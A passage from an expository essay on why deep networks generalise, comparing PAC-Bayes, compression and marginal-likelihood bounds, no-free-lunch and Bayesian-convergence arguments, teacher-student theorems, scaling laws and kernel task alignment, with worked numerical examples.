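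These comparisons were mostly about ordering. On tightness, Bazinet and colleagues find that most families of bounds have a serious drawback. For deep networks, VC-dimension bounds and bounds that use the size of the weights are both vacuous, and only the weight-based ones can be computed. PAC-Bayes and compression bounds are non-vacuous, but only for networks of a suitable form. Information-theoretic bounds need extra labelled data.

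### What no bound of a given kind can do

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, reported that some common bounds failed the third test, growing with the training set while the measured error fell. They also proved that uniform-convergence bounds must fail in some cases. Such a bound requires training error and generalisation error to be close for every function in some set at once, on nearly every training sample. In the cases they constructed, the bound fails even when the set is narrowed to the functions that gradient descent actually produces.

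A simplified version of their linear example shows why. Each label y is 1 or -1. The input x has one informative coordinate, equal to 0.1·y, and a million coordinates of Gaussian noise whose squares add up to about 2. One step of gradient descent from zero on 100 examples gives weights w proportional to the sum of y·x over those examples. If we set w equal to that sum, the score y·(w·x), which is positive when the prediction is right, comes out as follows:

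| Example | Score |
|---|---|
| New | 1, give or take 0.02 |
| From the training set | about 3, because its own noise adds 2 |
| From the training set, with the sign of its noise reversed | about -1 |

The classifier almost never errs on new examples, but it misclassifies every reversed example. The reversed training set is exactly as probable as the original. So for a typical sample, there is another sample from which gradient descent can produce a function with almost no true error but 100% error on the first sample. A bound that covers every such function must allow for a gap of about 100% between the two errors.

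The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not that every network is one. It also does not cover the marginal-likelihood bound, because the example depends on a good function that looks bad on a typical sample, and this bound only has to rule out a bad function that fits the sample by luck.

In *Fantastic generalization measures are nowhere to be found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true error for every data distribution and learning algorithm. They proved that in the overparameterised setting, no bound that uses only the training set and the learned function can be uniformly tight. Suppose a network fits 1,000 binary training labels. Its function may be correct on every input, or the correct labels for all the other inputs may be random. The error is 0% in the first case and about 50% in the second. A bound that uses only the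 training set and the function has the same value in both cases, so it must be off by at least about 25 points in one of them.

Bounds can also use knowledge of the learning algorithm, but Gastpar and colleagues show that if the algorithm does well on certain distributions, no bound for it can be uniformly tight. Their result still allows a bound that is tight on the problems people meet in practice and loose elsewhere, as a bound with a well-chosen prior would be.

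### Changing one training setting at a time

In *Position* (2025, revised 2026), Zhang and Louis propose a stricter check on the existing measures. Modest changes to the training method often leave a network's test error almost the same, so a measure that captures the cause of good generalisation should stay almost the same too. They call a measure fragile if it doesn't. Their main experiments use ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10.

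They begin with the path norm, one of the most respected measures that use the size of the weights. To calculate it, one squares every weight, feeds the network an input of all ones, adds up the outputs, divides by n and takes the square root. It avoids the rescaling problem that affects the KL term in weight-space PAC-Bayes bounds. On FashionMNIST, with training sets of 100 to 50,000 images, it behaved like this:

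| Training method | Size of the path norm | As the training set grows |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum, learning rate 0.01 | starts near 100,000 | falls steadily, faster than the error |
| Adam, learning rate 0.01 | around 0.1 | rises and falls |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | starts between 100,000 and 1 million | falls by a factor of about 10,000 |

The test error barely differed between the three methods. The path norm also failed to rank networks reliably when Zhang and Louis randomised a growing share of the training labels. With SGD at a learning rate of 0.001, it fell as the labels became noisier, but at 0.1 it rose.

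They then summarised each measure's instability in a single score, the typical ratio between its values in two runs whose test errors were within one percentage point of each other. They trained networks with seven learning rates, two optimisers, two stopping rules and eight random seeds, for two datasets and three architectures. The ratio was about 2.9 for the path norm and about 10^28 for the product of the layers' spectral norms (how much each layer can stretch its input). It was exactly 1 for the number of parameters, which is a poor guide to generalisation. Stability is therefore necessary but not sufficient, as Zhang and Louis acknowledge.

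One of their controls changes the weights without changing the function. In a network with suitable normalisation layers, multiplying the weights by a constant does not change the output. Zhang and Louis prove that for such a network, training at a fixed learning rate gives the same function at every step as training at an exponentially growing rate with adjusted weight decay. The weights in the second run grow without limit. In their experiments, the path norm and several PAC-Bayes measures grew by many orders of magnitude while the test error hardly changed.

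### A weight-space measure and the marginal-likelihood bound

Not every PAC-Bayes measure is this unstable. A standard one, which comes from a Gaussian prior centred on zero, is

√[ (‖w‖²/(4σ²) + ln(n/δ) + 10) / n ]

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and σ is the amount of random noise in the weights that the measure allows for. The measure typically differed by a factor of only about 1.7 between runs with similar errors, and it had done well in earlier comparisons. But for a given training method, its values on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 were nearly identical, and so were its slopes. This is because the formula divides by √n on every dataset, so only ‖w‖/σ can reflect how hard the data are, and in these experiments it hardly did.

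The marginal-likelihood bound did much better. It put the three datasets in the right order, reproduced the differences in slope, and rose steadily as the labels became noisier. The comparison is not exact, because Zhang and Louis computed this bound on versions of the datasets with only two classes. Valle-Pérez and Louis had reported similar results in 2020 from over 1,000 experiments with 19 architectures and five image datasets. Their bound also tracked finer differences between architectures, such as how a convolutional network pools neighbouring values.

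The slopes match because the bound is essentially -ln P(S)/n, which is a Bayesian learner's average log loss on the training labels. If its loss on the n-th label falls like n^-a, with a below 1, its average loss over the first n labels is about n^-a/(1 - a). The average therefore has the same slope as the loss on the n-th label and is higher only by a constant factor (1.4 if a is 0.3). So the bound follows the Bayesian learner's learning curve, and it will also follow SGD's if the two curves have the same slope.

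The most informative numbers in the audit come from shuffled pixels. Zhang and Louis trained a fully connected network and a ResNet-50 on 10,000 MNIST images. They repeated this after applying one fixed shuffle of the pixels to all the images, and again with independent random shuffles, which leave almost nothing to learn. The ranges cover two optimisers and two stopping rules:

| Network and pixels | Test error | Marginal-likelihood bound | Weight-space PAC-Bayes measure |
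|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, intact | 3.1–3.4% | 14.2% | 119–154% |
| Fully connected, one shared shuffle | 3.2–3.4% | 14.2% | 118–156% |
| Fully connected, independent shuffles | 48.8–49.8% | 53.2% | 179–240% |
| ResNet-50, intact | 1.4–2.5% | 10.1% | 442–1,540% |
| ResNet-50, one shared shuffle | 4.1–6.0% | 17.0% | 391–1,353% |
| ResNet-50, independent shuffles | 43.7–46.0% | 50.4% | 412–1,377% |

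Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way makes no difference to a fully connected network, which treats all pixels alike, but it harms a convolutional network, which looks for patterns among neighbouring pixels. The ResNet had a lower error than the fully connected network on intact images and a higher error on shuffled ones. The marginal-likelihood bound ranked the two networks in the same order as their errors in both cases. Shuffling raised the ResNet's bound from 10.1% to 17.0%, while the fully connected network's bound stayed at 14.2% and its error did not change. This is good evidence that the bound measures how well an architecture suits the data and not just how difficult the data are.

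The weight-space measure was vacuous throughout. For the ResNet, it was lower on the independently shuffled images than on the intact ones under all four training methods, although shuffling raised the error to nearly 50%.

The marginal-likelihood bound was only moderately tight. For the learnable versions of MNIST it was between about three and seven times the test error. The bound implies that the negative log probability of the labels under the ResNet's prior was about 1,050 nats for the intact images and about 7,000 for the independently shuffled images. Predicting 10,000 labels by tossing a coin gives 6,931 nats, so the prior was almost no help in predicting the labels of the shuffled images.

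### What the audit found about compression bounds

Lotfi and colleagues derive compression bounds that are tighter than most, and they claim in their paper's title that the bounds are tight enough to explain generalisation. Zhang and Louis dispute this claim by splitting the bound into the compressed network's training error and the KL term, which depends on the length of the compressed network's file.

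The compressed network's training error was large and rose towards its test error as the training set grew, while the KL term stayed almost flat. Zhang and Louis conclude that the bound is close to the test error mainly because the compressed network already makes many errors on its own training data. An ordinary network makes almost none, so they think we learn more from the bound about the compression scheme than about why the original network generalises. The published bounds for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were earlier evidence for this.

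A flat KL term also means that its contribution per example falls as 1/n on every dataset, however hard the dataset is. In a marginal-likelihood bound, the corresponding total keeps growing with the amount of data because the learner keeps making some errors, and the total grows faster on harder data.

The finding about the KL term is less damaging than it looks, because each curve in the audit fixes the number of trainable coordinates, which largely determines the length of the file. Lotfi and colleagues instead chose this number to suit the data, and their best file for CIFAR-10 was about three times as long as their best for MNIST. If Zhang and Louis had chosen the best number for each training-set size, the KL term would probably have grown. The point about training error does not depend on this choice.

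### What the marginal-likelihood bound leaves out

Zhang and Louis compute the marginal likelihood from the Gaussian process of the infinitely wide network, so it does not depend on the optimiser, the learning rate or the length of training. The bound therefore could not have failed the tests that change only those settings. They acknowledge this, and that the bound also cannot explain differences in error that the optimiser causes. In the table above, the ResNet trained on intact images had an error of 2.2% or 2.5% with SGD and 1.4% or 1.6% with Adam, but the bound is 10.1% in every case. The weight-space measure ranks the two optimisers correctly, with values above 1,500% for SGD and below 450% for Adam.

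Feature learning, which a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel cannot reproduce, is a more serious omission. Zhang and Louis note that it can be crucial to the slope of the learning curve on some datasets. They chose datasets on which Gaussian processes are known to match trained networks closely, so the good agreement there may not extend to tasks where finite networks do much better than Gaussian processes. They recommend repeating the audit on such tasks. They would count it in favour of a weight-based measure if it still tracked the error there and the marginal-likelihood bound did not.

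In the lecture slides *Inductive bias and feature-learning, two challenges understanding DNNs*, Louis (2025) argues that the bound's success is evidence about SGD. The theorem covers only exact Bayesian learners, so its success with SGD-trained networks would be surprising if the optimiser were an important source of bias. The argument works for large effects, but the bound is too loose to detect smaller ones, since errors of 2% and 8% would both satisfy a bound of 10.1%.

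Louis also helped to devise the marginal-likelihood bound, so the audit is partly a comparison of his own method with its rivals. The shuffled-pixel results are hard to attribute to a biased choice of tests, since the bound could have failed those tests. An independent repeat of the audit would still be useful.

### Whether marginal likelihood measures the right thing

*Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, which Lotfi also led, argues that even an exact marginal likelihood measures how well the prior predicts the training data, not how well the posterior predicts new data. A machine that starts with a worse prior than another can learn quickly and end up with the better posterior.

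For example, suppose two machines learn the same true function from 100 examples without noise. Machine A gives a thousandth of its prior to a function g that errs on 1% of inputs. In 37% of samples, g makes no error on any of the 100 examples, and suppose this is such a sample. Machine B gives a millionth of its prior to the true function. All the other functions in both priors fail to fit the data. With δ = 0.05, the results are:

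| | Marginal likelihood | Bound on the error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 1/1,000 | 14.2% | 1% |
| Machine B | 1/1,000,000 | 20.0% | 0% |

Both bounds are correct, but they rank the machines in the wrong order. Machine B loses about 20 bits in predicting the training labels and Machine A only 10, and the bound includes these early losses although they don't affect later predictions. More data would correct the ranking, because the chance that g fits 1,000 examples is about 1 in 23,000, and once g fails to fit one, Machine A has no function left that fits them all.

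The correction can take a long time. In an example from *Bayesian Model Selection*, the data are a sum of waves with nine frequencies, plus noise. One model includes all nine frequencies and the other only the lowest three. The larger model predicts new points better after about 50 training points, but the marginal likelihood favours the smaller model until there are 297 training points. The larger model's prior allows high frequencies to be as strong as low ones, so its first predictions are bad. A prior under which high frequencies tend to be weaker removes the problem.

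The paper proposes dropping the early terms. Its conditional marginal likelihood is the probability of the later examples once the model has learned from the earlier ones. This measure would not distinguish the two machines above if the earlier examples had already ruled out every function except g and the true one, because both machines would then predict the rest perfectly. *A Critical Exploration of "Bayesian Model Selection, Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization"*, a critique on the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, questions whether the conditional version suits deep learning. According to ICLR's summary of the argument, such scores can also favour models that generalise worse when data are scarce.

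The objection also applies to real networks. The 2022 paper ranked 25 convolutional networks of different depths and widths on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With a narrow prior over the weights, networks with a higher marginal likelihood tended to be more accurate. With wider priors they tended to be less accurate, although the prior's width had little effect on accuracy.

This appears to contradict Valle-Pérez and Louis's success in comparing architectures because the two groups calculated different things. The 2022 ranking used the Laplace approximation, which fits a single Gaussian around the trained weights. Unlike the exact marginal likelihood, that approximation penalises networks for having many parameters even when their functions are simple. The Gaussian-process version avoids this penalty because it works with functions, but it treats every network as infinitely wide, so it would give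 the same value to two of those 25 networks that differed only in width, whatever their errors.

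## What the world must be like for the bound to help

The marginal-likelihood bound was low for intact digits and about 50% for independently shuffled ones because the networks' priors happen to suit digits. The theorem does not explain why they do. This point is crucial for Skalse, because a guarantee relative to the machine's prior helps us only if we also believe that the prior resembles the problems we are likely to face. That belief is about the world, so a proof cannot establish it, though it can show exactly what the world would have to be like for the guarantee to help.

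### The average over all functions

David Wolpert proved the best-known "no free lunch" theorem for learning in *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996). If every possible target function gets equal weight, all learning algorithms have the same average error on inputs outside the training set.

Suppose the training set for a Boolean function of seven bits contains 100 of the 128 possible inputs. Each way of labelling the other 28 inputs gives exactly one function that fits the training data. On each unseen input, half of these functions output 1 and half output 0, so any prediction is wrong for half of them. Averaged over these functions, picking whichever of two candidates did worse on held-out data therefore works as well as picking the one that did better.

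The equal weighting is itself a prior, and an extreme one, because it treats the labels of different inputs as independent coin tosses, so the labels already seen carry no information about the rest. Real data easily rule this out. Suppose a network labels 10,000 test images from two classes with an error of 5%. If coin tosses had produced the labels, the chance of doing that well would be below 2^-7,100. Someone completely certain of the uniform prior would still expect a 50% chance of error on the next image. But if they had given even a millionth of their prior probability to the hypothesis that the network is 95% accurate, that hypothesis would now have almost all of the posterior probability.

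Wolpert also proved a version that averages over all priors instead of all functions, with the same result. This means a learner's success depends on which distribution of problems the world has, and it is not enough to reply that the distribution is non-uniform.

Goldblum and colleagues reply, in a 2023 preprint on Kolmogorov complexity that Wilson cites, that real problems are compressible. A model that predicts labels well provides a short code for them, and almost no labellings drawn uniformly at random have one. Goldblum and colleagues also found that networks designed for images could compress the labels of datasets from unrelated fields, which suggests that a general preference for simplicity suits many kinds of data.

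This answers the objection based on a uniform average over problems, but it does not establish the match between the machine's prior and real problems that Skalse asks for. A short program can compute parity, yet the transformers that Kövér and colleagues trained never learned it properly. A given machine will do well only if real problems are simple in the particular sense that the machine favours.

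### The Bayesian's confidence in herself

Philosophers made a similar complaint about Bayesian reasoning long before anyone applied it to neural networks. They objected that a Bayesian can prove she will do well only according to her own prior.

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Philip Dawid considered a forecaster who announces a probability of rain every day and then learns whether it rained. If she is a coherent Bayesian, she must be certain that in the long run it will rain on 30% of the days for which she says 30%, and likewise for every other figure. But if it rains exactly on the days when she puts the chance below 50%, her forecasts will be badly wrong forever, even though she gives this pattern a probability of zero.

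Gordon Belot (2013) sharpened the complaint in *Bayesian Orgulity* (an old word for pride). The theorems he criticises imply that a Bayesian is certain her opinions will converge to the truth as evidence accumulates. He pointed out that she can be certain of this even when failure is typical in one mathematical sense.

For example, a Bayesian learner might observe an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and consider the hypothesis that only 0s appear from some point on. Her prior gives half its weight to fair coin tosses and spreads the other half over all the sequences that end in 0s for ever. Whatever she has seen so far, a long enough run of 0s will make her confident of the hypothesis, and a suitable stretch of ordinary-looking tosses will make her doubt it again. Some sequences keep alternating between such runs and stretches, so her opinion never settles. She gives these sequences a total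 probability of zero, but no finite amount of data can exclude them, and the set of them is large in the topological sense.

Simon Huttegger replied in 2015 that the worry mostly disappears if we look at large but finite numbers of observations. At any finite stage, a Bayesian can give some probability to being far from the truth, which is the modesty Belot wanted. Adam Elga replied in *Bayesian Humility* (2016) that the convergence theorems require countable additivity, the rule that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events occurs equals the sum of their probabilities. Some Bayesians reject that rule, and they can consistently doubt that their opinions will converge.

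Both replies defend the Bayesian against the charge of irrational pride. They would not answer Skalse's complaint, because he asks whether anyone else should expect the learner to succeed. Learning machines raise much the same question. After one example, the input (0,0) with label 0, the 27-setting unit assigns probability 1/6 to label 1 on the input (1,0). That forecast is calibrated if the true function is drawn from the unit's own prior, but if all 16 functions are equally likely, the label is 1 half the time. The average-case theorem's guarantee likewise assumes that the truth is drawn from the learner's own prior.

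The parallel fails for the other bounds. The confidence level in a PAC-Bayes bound refers to the actual process that generates the training samples, not to the learner's beliefs. The bound for each truth holds for every function with positive prior mass, without exceptions of probability zero. Dawid's perverse weather is special because the forecaster loses at least one bit every day, which by this bound means that no forecasting rule with positive mass in her prior can do much better than coin-tossing either.

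Another difference is that Belot objects to what Bayesians believe about the infinite long run, whereas Skalse asks about small samples and thinks that generalisation from unlimited data is no mystery. A network's prior also does not have to be anyone's belief. An engineer can use a network while doubting that its prior suits the task, and can settle the question with a test set.

### A small network inside a large one

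Recent theorems replace the condition that "the prior matches the world" with a more definite one, that a small network can compute the true function. Researchers call the small network the "teacher" and the large network, which learns from the data, the "student".

Buzaglo and colleagues count how many settings of the student compute the same function as the teacher. Take a network with one hidden layer and no offsets, in which each weight has one of Q possible values, including zero. A student copies the teacher if some of its hidden units have the teacher's weights and the outgoing weights of the surplus units are zero. If there are d0 inputs, and the teacher has k hidden units and the student K, this fixes d0·k + K weights. A random student therefore computes the teacher's function with probability at least

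p = Q^-(d0·k + K)

To turn this into a guarantee, they imagine that guess and check draws its candidates in advance.

1. After a few times 1/p draws, the list of candidates almost certainly contains a copy of the teacher. Guess and check stops there at the latest, since the copy fits every training example.
2. A function with an error above ε fits n independent examples with probability at most e^(-εn).
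3. The chance that any such function on the list fits is at most the length of the list times e^(-εn). This is small once n exceeds ln(1/p)/ε by a modest margin.

The exact condition for an error below ε with probability 1 - δ is n > [ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)] / ε. Suppose there are 100 inputs, a teacher with 5 hidden units, a student with 1,000, and four possible values for each weight. For an error below 5% with 95% confidence, the guarantees require:

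| Learner | Weights that count | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Network of the teacher's size, any fitting function | 505 | 14,000 |
| Student, random fitting setting | 1,500 | 42,000 |
| Student, any fitting function | 101,000 | 2.8 million |

The random student has 200 times as many weights as a learner that knew the right size from the start, but it needs only three times as much data. With 100,000 examples, settings that fit the data but err at least 5% of the time on new examples would almost certainly make up less than one part in 10^210 of all the settings that fit. Buzaglo and colleagues note that a training algorithm would have to be strongly biased towards this tiny set to generalise badly.

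In a deeper network, matching the teacher with a wider student requires fixing more weights. Each of the teacher's units must receive no input from the surplus units in the layer below, so a layer with 10 teacher units among 1,000 student units has about 10,000 of its million weights fixed. If every unit also has its own adjustable multiplier, as many practical networks do in some form, setting a surplus unit's multiplier to zero switches it off, and only about 2,100 parameters in that layer need particular values.

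The advantage of short descriptions comes entirely from the redundancy. An appendix describes a machine whose parameters are strings of bits, and which ignores everything after the first end marker. It favours short descriptions for the same reason as Bushnaq's programs. If the machine instead accepts only strings that finish exactly at the marker, no bits are spare, so every description has equal weight and short ones lose their advantage. Redundancy also explains why a random draw succeeds where choosing the single most probable setting would not. Under a flat prior all settings are equally probable, and only their functions differ in total weight.

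### How small the teacher would have to be

Nobody knows the size of the teacher for a real dataset. Buzaglo and colleagues therefore work backwards from ImageNet, and calculate how small a teacher would have to be for the bound to match the errors of two standard convolutional networks, using two-bit weights. For ResNet18, with an error of 30%, the teacher could have about 241,000 parameters and one eighth as many channels per layer as the student. For ResNet50, with an error of 25%, it could have about 159,000 and one twentieth as many channels. (The theorem covers two classes and ImageNet has 1,000, so these are illustrations.)

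They conclude that the bound is consistent with a teacher of non-trivial size, which could compute very complicated functions. But the teacher has to label every image correctly, and 241,000 two-bit weights take up only 60 KB. The best ImageNet file that Lotfi and colleagues found was 46 KB, and the network in it misclassified nearly three quarters of its training images. A much better network of about that size may exist, since training methods often fail to find good small networks, but a perfect one seems implausible. Another problem is that the permitted size shrinks with the error to be explained, so the more accurate network needs a smaller teacher, even though the true function is the same.

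A more realistic theorem allows the teacher some mistakes, but the amount of data it requires grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. At an error margin of 5%, that is an extra factor of 20.

### A shorter proof

Dziugaite and Roy (2025), in *The Size of Teachers as a Measure of Data Complexity*, derive the result for random networks from a PAC-Bayes bound that covers a single draw from the posterior. This kind of argument is short when there is no noise.

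1. A function f with error E(f) fits n independent examples with probability (1 - E(f))^n. Give f a score of 1/(1 - E(f))^n if it fits the sample and 0 if it does not. The score then averages 1 over samples.
2. The average of this score over functions drawn from the prior is also 1, because the prior does not depend on the sample.
3. The posterior is the prior restricted to the fitting functions and divided by P(S). If we draw a sample, and then one function from the posterior, the quantity P(S)/(1 - E(f))^n therefore has an average of 1. It exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ.
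4. Taking logarithms, with probability at least 1 - δ,

-ln(1 - E(f)) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(1/δ)] / n

5. Every copy of the teacher fits every sample, so P(S) is at least p, and we can replace ln(1/P(S)) with ln(1/p).

In the example with 1,000 hidden units, this reduces the number of examples needed from 41,800 to about 40,600. The gain is small, but the proof shows how the teacher theorems relate to the marginal-likelihood bound. Up to step 4, the proof gives nearly the same bound that Valle Pérez and colleagues used, which leaves the size of P(S) unexplained. Step 5 adds a reason why P(S) might be large, but it loosens the bound, since many functions other than the teacher will also fit the sample.

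Dziugaite and Roy prove a similar result for a Gibbs posterior, which weights each setting by its prior times e^(-β × training error) for some constant β. This posterior favours settings that fit the data but doesn't require a perfect fit, so it allows for a teacher that makes mistakes. The error of a setting drawn at random from it is at most the error of any teacher plus a penalty that grows with that teacher's size. Because this holds for every teacher, we don't need to know which one gives the lowest total.

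### Teacher size and scaling laws

This suggests a way to measure how complicated a dataset is. Dziugaite and Roy define its complexity C(ε) as the size of the smallest network with an error of at most ε. A dataset's complexity therefore depends on the error allowed. Telling most cats from most dogs may take a small network, while classifying the last 1% of photographs correctly takes a huge one.

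For a learner trained on n examples, their bound has the form

error ≤ the smallest value, over all ε, of ε + constant × √(ε · C(ε) / n)

If C(ε) grows like ε^-p as ε shrinks, the two terms balance when ε is about n^(-1/(p+1)), so the error falls as a power of the amount of data. With p = 2, halving the error takes a teacher four times as large and eight times as many examples. If C(ε) grows only as a power of log(1/ε), the error falls roughly as 1/n. If it grows exponentially in a power of 1/ε, the error falls only about as fast as 1/log n.

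Researchers observe power laws of this kind when they measure neural scaling laws, the regular decline of error as data or model size grows. Dziugaite and Roy work backwards from these measurements to infer how fast the complexity must grow. Suppose the error on some benchmark falls as n^-0.3. If the complexity grew like ε^-p for any p below 2.3, the bound would guarantee a faster decline than this. The complexity must therefore grow at least as fast as about ε^-2.3, so each halving of the error needs a teacher roughly five times as large or more.

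The inference assumes that the bound applies to the learner that produced the curve. Scaling laws come from networks trained by SGD, so a slow decline could reflect poor optimisation instead of complicated data. The inference can also only use a slow decline as evidence against the existence of small teachers, but a guarantee requires evidence that they exist.

Teacher size is not the only explanation for the power laws. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Dyer, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) separates "variance-limited" scaling, which follows from a well-behaved limit of infinite data or width, from "resolution-limited" scaling, whose exponent depends on the intrinsic dimension of the data, the number of independent ways in which realistic inputs vary. A power law alone does not show whether teacher size or data dimension is the right explanation, and the two may be compatible, since functions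 of many variables tend to need large networks.

### Continuous weights and wrong labels

The counting argument fails for ordinary networks because their weights are continuous. An exact copy of the teacher requires particular weights to be exactly zero, and the set of such settings has zero volume. Madhow and Wang adapt the argument to ReLU networks of any depth, with weights drawn uniformly between -M and M. They construct a region of settings that nearly copy the teacher, and call these settings deep lifts.

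1. Some of the student's units carry the teacher's computation. The weights between them may vary slightly around the teacher's values.
2. The surplus units get strongly negative offsets and only very small weights from the carrying units. Their input is always negative, so a ReLU outputs zero.
3. Every weight that leaves a surplus unit can take any value between -M and M, because it multiplies zero.

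With 5 carrying units in a layer of 1,000, this leaves 995,000 of about a million parameters free. The other 6,000 or so must lie in narrow intervals, and the width of those intervals determines the volume.

If the teacher has width w and depth d and the student has width W and depth D, a random setting of the student's weights that fits the data has error at most about wdWD/n, ignoring constants and logarithms. The error is the probability that a new prediction is off by more than a fixed tolerance. The factor d arises because small changes in the weights can grow from layer to layer, so the intervals around the weights must be much narrower when the teacher is deep. The factor is smaller for some deep teachers, in which these changes grow less.

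For w = 5, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the product wdWD is 150,000. The student has between 9 and 10 million parameters, depending on the number of inputs. The usual capacity bounds for such networks grow with the number of parameters times the depth, which here is about 90 million, roughly 600 times wdWD.

The logarithms offset much of this gain. Suppose there are ten inputs between -1 and 1, weights in the same range and a tolerance of 0.01. In the full formula, the factor of 3 for the teacher's depth then becomes about 69, and the 150,000 becomes 3.4 million. Another constant grows with the number of inputs. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing in this case without millions of examples. It is better evidence about how the error depends on the sizes of the two networks than about the error of any actual network.

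The bound can also help when the target is a smooth function that is not itself a small network. Approximation theory limits how large a teacher such a function needs, and the theorem turns this limit into a learning rate. For functions of p inputs with smoothness β, roughly the number of derivatives they have, the average error falls as n^(-β/(β+2p)). With ten inputs and β = 10, halving the error takes 8 times as much data. With β = 2, it takes about 2,000 times as much. Smoothness is an assumption about the world that predates neural networks, so it is harder to dismiss as a restatement of the machine's own prior.

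Madhow and Wang also let an adversary alter m of the training labels by a limited amount. The random network must fit the altered labels too, yet the theorem still limits how often it differs from the true function on new inputs. To show that some fairly small network fits the altered data, the proof adds a small component to the teacher that changes its output only in a tiny interval around each altered example, so that it matches the altered label. The random network need not contain anything like this component.

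The bound becomes about W(wD + m)d/n, up to logarithms, so altered labels loosen it greatly. If an adversary alters a fraction q of the labels, the guaranteed error is at least about Wq. With W = 1,000, the bound is therefore useless unless fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong. Actual performance seems much better. When Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the MNIST labels, their approximate posterior draws erred only 5.8% of the time. The researchers also acknowledge that, with a constant share of wrong labels, the guarantee holds only over a range of sample sizes and eventually gets worse as data accumulate.

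They describe the unrealistic learning rule as the main limitation of their work. But the rule is also essential to the work, because the optimiser cannot be responsible for what a random draw achieves.

### Whether the teacher assumes the answer

A commenter under Skalse's post gave an informal version of the teacher argument, saying that a wide network finds many redundant solutions to data from a narrower one. Skalse asked whether this assumes that the network's bias matches our expectations about the world. The commenter replied that it assumes only that small networks describe the process behind the data well. Skalse answered that the two assumptions are equivalent if we also assume that networks favour functions that small networks can compute. He thought this extra assumption would not be hard to justify.

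His logic is sound, but he treats the added claim only briefly. That claim is about the machine, and it is false for a lookup table or for the bit-string machine without spare bits. For ReLU networks with continuous weights and arbitrary depth, it was proved only in 2026. The theorems split the premise about matching into a part that mathematicians can prove and a part about the world, and only the part about the world remains an assumption.

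The no-free-lunch theorem rules out a useful guarantee without some assumption about the world, so making one is not in itself a flaw in a theorem. The assumption is a problem only if it is nearly the same as the conclusion, and here the two differ somewhat. The theorem assumes that a single small network exists and draws a conclusion about nearly all the settings of a large network that fit a finite sample.

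The premise is still hard to test. Finding a small, accurate network would confirm it, but failing to find one proves little. The premise also does not set neural networks apart from other machines in the way that Skalse wanted. His polynomial machine gives extra prior mass to functions whose long products of parameters are zero, so it too learns quickly when the true function has a small description as a polynomial. To explain why networks do better than polynomials, we would need to know that real problems have small descriptions as networks more often than as polynomials. The teacher theorems make this condition precise but do not show that it holds.

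### Measuring the match

In kernel regression, we can compare the prior directly with the target. The method predicts with the posterior mean of a Gaussian process, using the same formula as for very wide networks.

The kernel and the distribution of inputs together determine a list of patterns, which are uncorrelated functions that can be combined to build any function the machine can learn. Each pattern k has an eigenvalue η_k, which is how much of that pattern a target drawn from the prior would contain on average. The power a_k is how much of it the actual target contains. We can then judge how well the prior matches the target by comparing the eigenvalues with the powers.

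Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Spectral bias and task-model alignment explain generalization*, derived a formula for the learning curve from the two lists. If the labels contain no noise and the learner fits them exactly, the average squared error after n examples is

error = [1 / (1 - γ)] × the sum over k of a_k · (κ / (κ + n·η_k))²

The number κ solves Σ_k η_k / (κ + n·η_k) = 1, and γ = Σ_k n·η_k² / (κ + n·η_k)². The fraction κ/(κ + n·η_k) is the part of pattern k that the learner has typically not yet picked up. It shrinks fastest for patterns with large eigenvalues η_k, so the learner picks those up first.

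Suppose the prior expects half of the target's power to lie in 10 patterns, with an eigenvalue of 0.05 each, and the other half in 1,000 patterns, with an eigenvalue of 0.0005 each. The errors, as a share of the target's total power, are:

| Where the target's power lies | After 100 examples | After 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| In the 10 favoured patterns | 1% | 0.0001% |
| In the other 1,000 patterns | 99% | 1% |

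Both rows have the same machine, prior and amount of data, but after 100 examples the learner has learned one target almost completely and the other hardly at all.

Canatar and colleagues measure how well a task suits a kernel by adding up the target's power in order of decreasing eigenvalue. The sooner the total approaches 100%, the better the match. The total rises faster for telling the digits 0 and 1 apart than for 8 and 9, and kernel regression learns the first task from fewer examples. Their predicted learning curves agreed closely with experiments on real images, which matters because they derived the formula with a method from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous.

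The calculation requires labels for the whole dataset, because computing the target's power in each pattern requires knowing the target. It is therefore better suited to explaining a learning curve than to forecasting one for a new problem. It also assumes that the kernel stays fixed. A network that learns features changes its kernel as it trains, and can move a pattern from the 1,000 into the favoured group, so the initial kernel's match with the target may understate how quickly the network will learn.
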